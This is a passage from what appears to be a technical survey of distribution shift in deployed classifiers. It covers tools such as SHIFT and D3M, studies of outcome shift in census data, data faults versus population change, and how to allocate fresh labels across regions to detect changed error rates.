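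Singh and colleagues then applied SHIFT to a network that predicts whether people have public health insurance. They trained the network on census records from Nebraska and used it in Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7 points lower. SHIFT found both kinds of shift. The subgroup from the outcome test made up about half of the Louisiana records, and the network's accuracy on that subgroup fell by 19.4 points. Demographic variables could explain both shifts.

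They used this result to update the model only for the subgroup and variables that SHIFT had identified. AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks people with insurance above people without it, was 69.2% for the original model, 73.0% after retraining for everyone and 74.8% after the targeted update. In one subgroup, retraining for everyone gave an AUROC of 41.8%, worse than guessing, while the targeted update gave 66.4%. But the intervals for the two updates overlap in both comparisons, and the retrained model did especially badly in this subgroup, so the difference is probably exaggerated.

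The second case was a model that predicts unplanned readmission. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points when it moved from an academic hospital to a hospital that serves a different population. In a subgroup containing 41.8% of the new patients, covariate shift lowered accuracy by 15.4 points. The number of emergency department visits ranked first among the variables for both kinds of shift. Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test no longer found a significant loss from covariate shift.

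### How common is outcome shift?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, looked for outcome shift in five collections of tabular data, mostly by moving models between states or cities. To separate the two kinds of shift, they used the method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which compares error rates on inputs that are common in both places. The table shows seven of their cases. The last column shows how much of the variation in new accuracy among models their old accuracy explains:

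| Task | Change | Loss of accuracy | Share due to outcome shift | Explained by old accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 51% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 19% |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 37% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 38% |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 4% |
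| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 75% |
| Income | Mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 84% |

Liu and colleagues created the last case by changing the mix of ages within California, because covariate shift dominated so few of the natural cases. Accuracy in the old place predicted accuracy in the new one well only in the two cases with little outcome shift. In the others, the model that did best in the old place was often not the best in the new one.

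Outcome shift caused more than half of the loss in 87.2% of the 169 pairs of places or years in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Elsewhere the paper reports that outcome shift was the main cause in 80%. These figures cover only large losses, and the pairs are not independent because many share a data set. The August 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), covers eight data sets and 172 pairs, and outcome shift is still the most common type.

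Liu and colleagues suspect that tabular datasets lack important variables. A census record doesn't include the state of the local economy, so the same record can go with a different income in Puerto Rico than elsewhere. They expect outcome shift to be rarer for images, because a photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to name the object in it.

They also propose a way to find the regions where the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed most:

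1. Train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.
2. Use its answers to weight each input so that only inputs common in both places count. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new densities, the weighted inputs have a density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)).
3. Train one model on the old labels and one on the new labels, using these weights.
4. Train a shallow decision tree to predict how far apart the two models' answers are. The branches with the largest differences are the regions.

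The weighting gives little weight to inputs where one model has hardly any data. An input with density 1 in both models' data counts about fifty times as much as one with densities of 1 and 0.01.

With 20,000 labelled records from California and 4,000 from Puerto Rico, the method identified people with a college education who work in business and education. These regions aren't necessarily where the old classifier now fails. In a two-class task, a 30-point change in the probability of the class it predicts can raise or lower its error rate by 30 points. A developer should also confirm the regions on fresh labels, because the tree selects the largest differences.

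### When the record changes but the case doesn't

The readmission model received different numbers of emergency visits partly because the hospitals extracted them differently. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate such faults from changes in the population. They distinguish a case's true attributes X from its recorded attributes X*, which are all the classifier receives. A fault changes X* but not X or the correct answer.

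Their main example is a classifier that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. The service calculates each user's activity by joining a table of users to a table of listening events. If the join fails, the system records zero activity for people who listen every day.

Suppose 1,000 users are inactive and 60% of them will cancel. The classifier predicts "cancel" for every record with zero activity, so its error rate on these users is 40%. A failed join then records zero activity for 4,000 active users, 5% of whom will cancel. Now 800 of the 5,000 users with zero recorded activity will cancel, so the error rate is 84%. This is an outcome shift for the classifier because the same record now has a different probability of "cancel", even though the relation between real activity and cancelling hasn't changed.

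If users had really stopped listening, the records could look the same, but the old error rate of 40% would still apply. Leest and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the classifier's F1 score without new labels. Reweighting assumes a change in the population. Optimal transport matches each new record to an old one and copies its correct answer, which assumes a fault in the data. The table gives the average mistake in the estimated score:

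| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was true and did worse than assuming no change when it wasn't.

The system's logs can often be used to tell which assumption is right, which the inputs alone can't, because the logs record which joins failed and how old each piece of data is. Leest and colleagues use these logs to reproduce the fault on old records with known answers. If half of the joins now fail, they make half of the joins fail in the old data and fill the gaps as the live system does. They then reweight the old records to match the new population, using only attributes that the fault didn't affect, and measure how often the classifier is wrong. To estimate how much a repair would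 help, they repeat the test without that fault. The same altered records could also give a new error rate for each region of a map.

On twelve tabular data sets with simulated missing values, the average error in estimated accuracy was 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for reweighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change. On the music service's data, the corresponding errors were 3.0, 4.9 and 13.5. In a twelve-week simulation, the most noticeable fault wasn't always the most harmful. One week, a join failed for many users, but repairing it would have helped little, while correcting a changed list of payment methods would have helped most.

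These faults were artificial, and in the main tests the method was given their exact details, which made the task easier than it would be in a real system. The method also assumes that the correct answers haven't changed for cases that match on the attributes used for reweighting. In the eighth week of the simulation, performance fell sharply as the share of users who cancelled nearly doubled, but the estimate didn't show the drop. Nobody has established the cause, but a change in the correct answers for matching cases would produce this pattern.

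### Detecting failures without labels

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present D3M, an alarm that uses only new inputs. It relies on disagreement between classifiers that do about equally well on familiar data:

1. Train a network whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. Random draws from these ranges produce alternative sets of answers.
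2. For a batch of familiar inputs, draw many alternative sets and record the largest share of answers that differ from the network's usual ones. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Do the same for a batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if the result is higher than for 90% of the familiar batches.

D3M was tested on three data sets on which the networks were known to do worse. With batches of 50 new inputs, it raised an alarm 69% of the time for heart disease records, 74% for a new collection of small photographs and 99% for tissue images from another hospital. With batches of 10, the figures were 38%, 40% and 89%. It gave few false alarms on hospital records from several years in which performance hardly fell.

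Nguyen and colleagues define a failure as a rise in the error rate, even if the correct answers have changed. But when they prove that disagreement reveals failures, they assume that every input has the same correct answer during training and in use. This assumption avoids the argument from identical inputs, because two deployments with identical inputs then have identical answers. It also means D3M can't detect the new diagnostic guideline. The patients' records are the same as before, so D3M raises an alarm for about 10% of batches whether or not the hospital has adopted the guideline.

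To show that more disagreement means more errors, the proof also requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small error rate and κ limits how much the probability of any set of inputs can change. The inputs on which two classifiers disagree are such a set, so disagreement can rise by at most κ and the condition can never be met. Only the experiments therefore support the claim that more disagreement means more errors.

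### What fresh labels can detect

Fresh labels show whether the correct answers have changed. If the cause is a new rule, such as the diagnostic guideline, a developer can apply it to the stored evaluation inputs and recalculate the whole map. If the world has changed, as with the new fraud, the developer has to label new cases.

Suppose a region has an error rate of 3%. The developer labels a random sample of new inputs from it and raises an alarm if the number of errors reaches a limit:

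| New labels | Errors needed for an alarm | False alarm if the rate is still 3% | Alarm if the rate is 6% | Alarm if the rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 4% | 19% | 46% |
| 100 | 7 | 3% | 39% | 88% |
| 200 | 11 | 4% | 66% | 99% |

With 100 labels, the developer will usually notice a rise to 10% but will miss a doubling to 6% more often than not.

These figures assume that the old rate is exactly 3%. If that rate was estimated from 42 errors in 1,400 inputs, its Wilson interval runs from 2.2% to 4.0%. If the true rate was 4%, an alarm set at 7 errors in 100 goes off falsely in about 11% of checks. Even at exactly 3%, checking 20 regions with 100 labels each gives a 47% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring a second sample of 100 to confirm each alarm reduces false alarms in a region to about one in a thousand checks, but detects a rise to 10% only 78% of the time.

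After an alarm at 7 errors in 100, the interval for the new error rate runs from 3.4% to 13.7%. The old labels can't narrow it, because they may no longer be correct.

A change can also be too small to show in a region's average error rate. If a new rule affects 2% of the inputs in the region and the classifier gets nearly all of those wrong, the region's error rate rises from 3% to about 5%. The test with 100 labels detects this increase about one time in five.

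### Dividing the labels among regions

Outcome shift can occur in regions where the classifier used to make few errors, so checking only the high-error regions of an old map can miss it. The patients affected by the new guideline were in a region with an error rate of 3%. The better a classifier has learned the old rule, the more often it is wrong where the new rule differs.

Suppose the developer of the road-camera classifier can label 300 new photographs a month. There are several ways to divide them, using the summer shares and error rates:

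| Region | Share of inputs | Old error rate | Labels by share | Labels for the most precise overall rate | Equal labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 70% | 3% | 210 | 159 | 100 |
| Dusk | 25% | 12% | 75 | 108 | 100 |
| Night | 5% | 58% | 15 | 33 | 100 |

A developer gets the most precise estimate of the overall error rate by making the number of labels in region j proportional to pⱼ · √(rⱼ(1 − rⱼ)), where pⱼ is the region's share of inputs and rⱼ is its error rate. Using the old error rates for rⱼ works well if they are roughly right, but those rates are what the developer wants to check. A region with no known errors would get no labels, so the developer would never discover that it had changed.

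Dividing the labels in proportion to each region's share of the inputs leaves only 15 for the night. If 9 of those are errors, the interval for the night's error rate runs from 36% to 80%. Giving every region the same number of labels allows a useful test in each, including an 88% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 10% during the day. That 7-point rise would add 4.9 points to the overall error rate, while the same rise at night would add only 0.35.

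Where to spend the labelling budget also depends on how the classifier's answers are used. If the operator already sends every night photograph to a person, that person's answers provide labels without using the budget, and the classifier's mistakes at night do no harm. The developer can spend the whole budget on the day and dusk photographs, where nobody checks the answers. It is sensible to draw some of these labels at random from all the photographs in use, because a change may affect a kind of vehicle that appears in every region.

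After an alarm, the developer can collect most of the next labels where the answers seem to have changed. Liu and colleagues tried this for retraining, comparing 250 new labels from the region their method had identified in Puerto Rico with 250 from the whole territory. They concluded that targeted collection can be useful, but they describe the comparison as an illustration, not a rigorous test. The method needs labels from the new place before it can identify a region, so a developer can't use it to decide where to collect the first ones.
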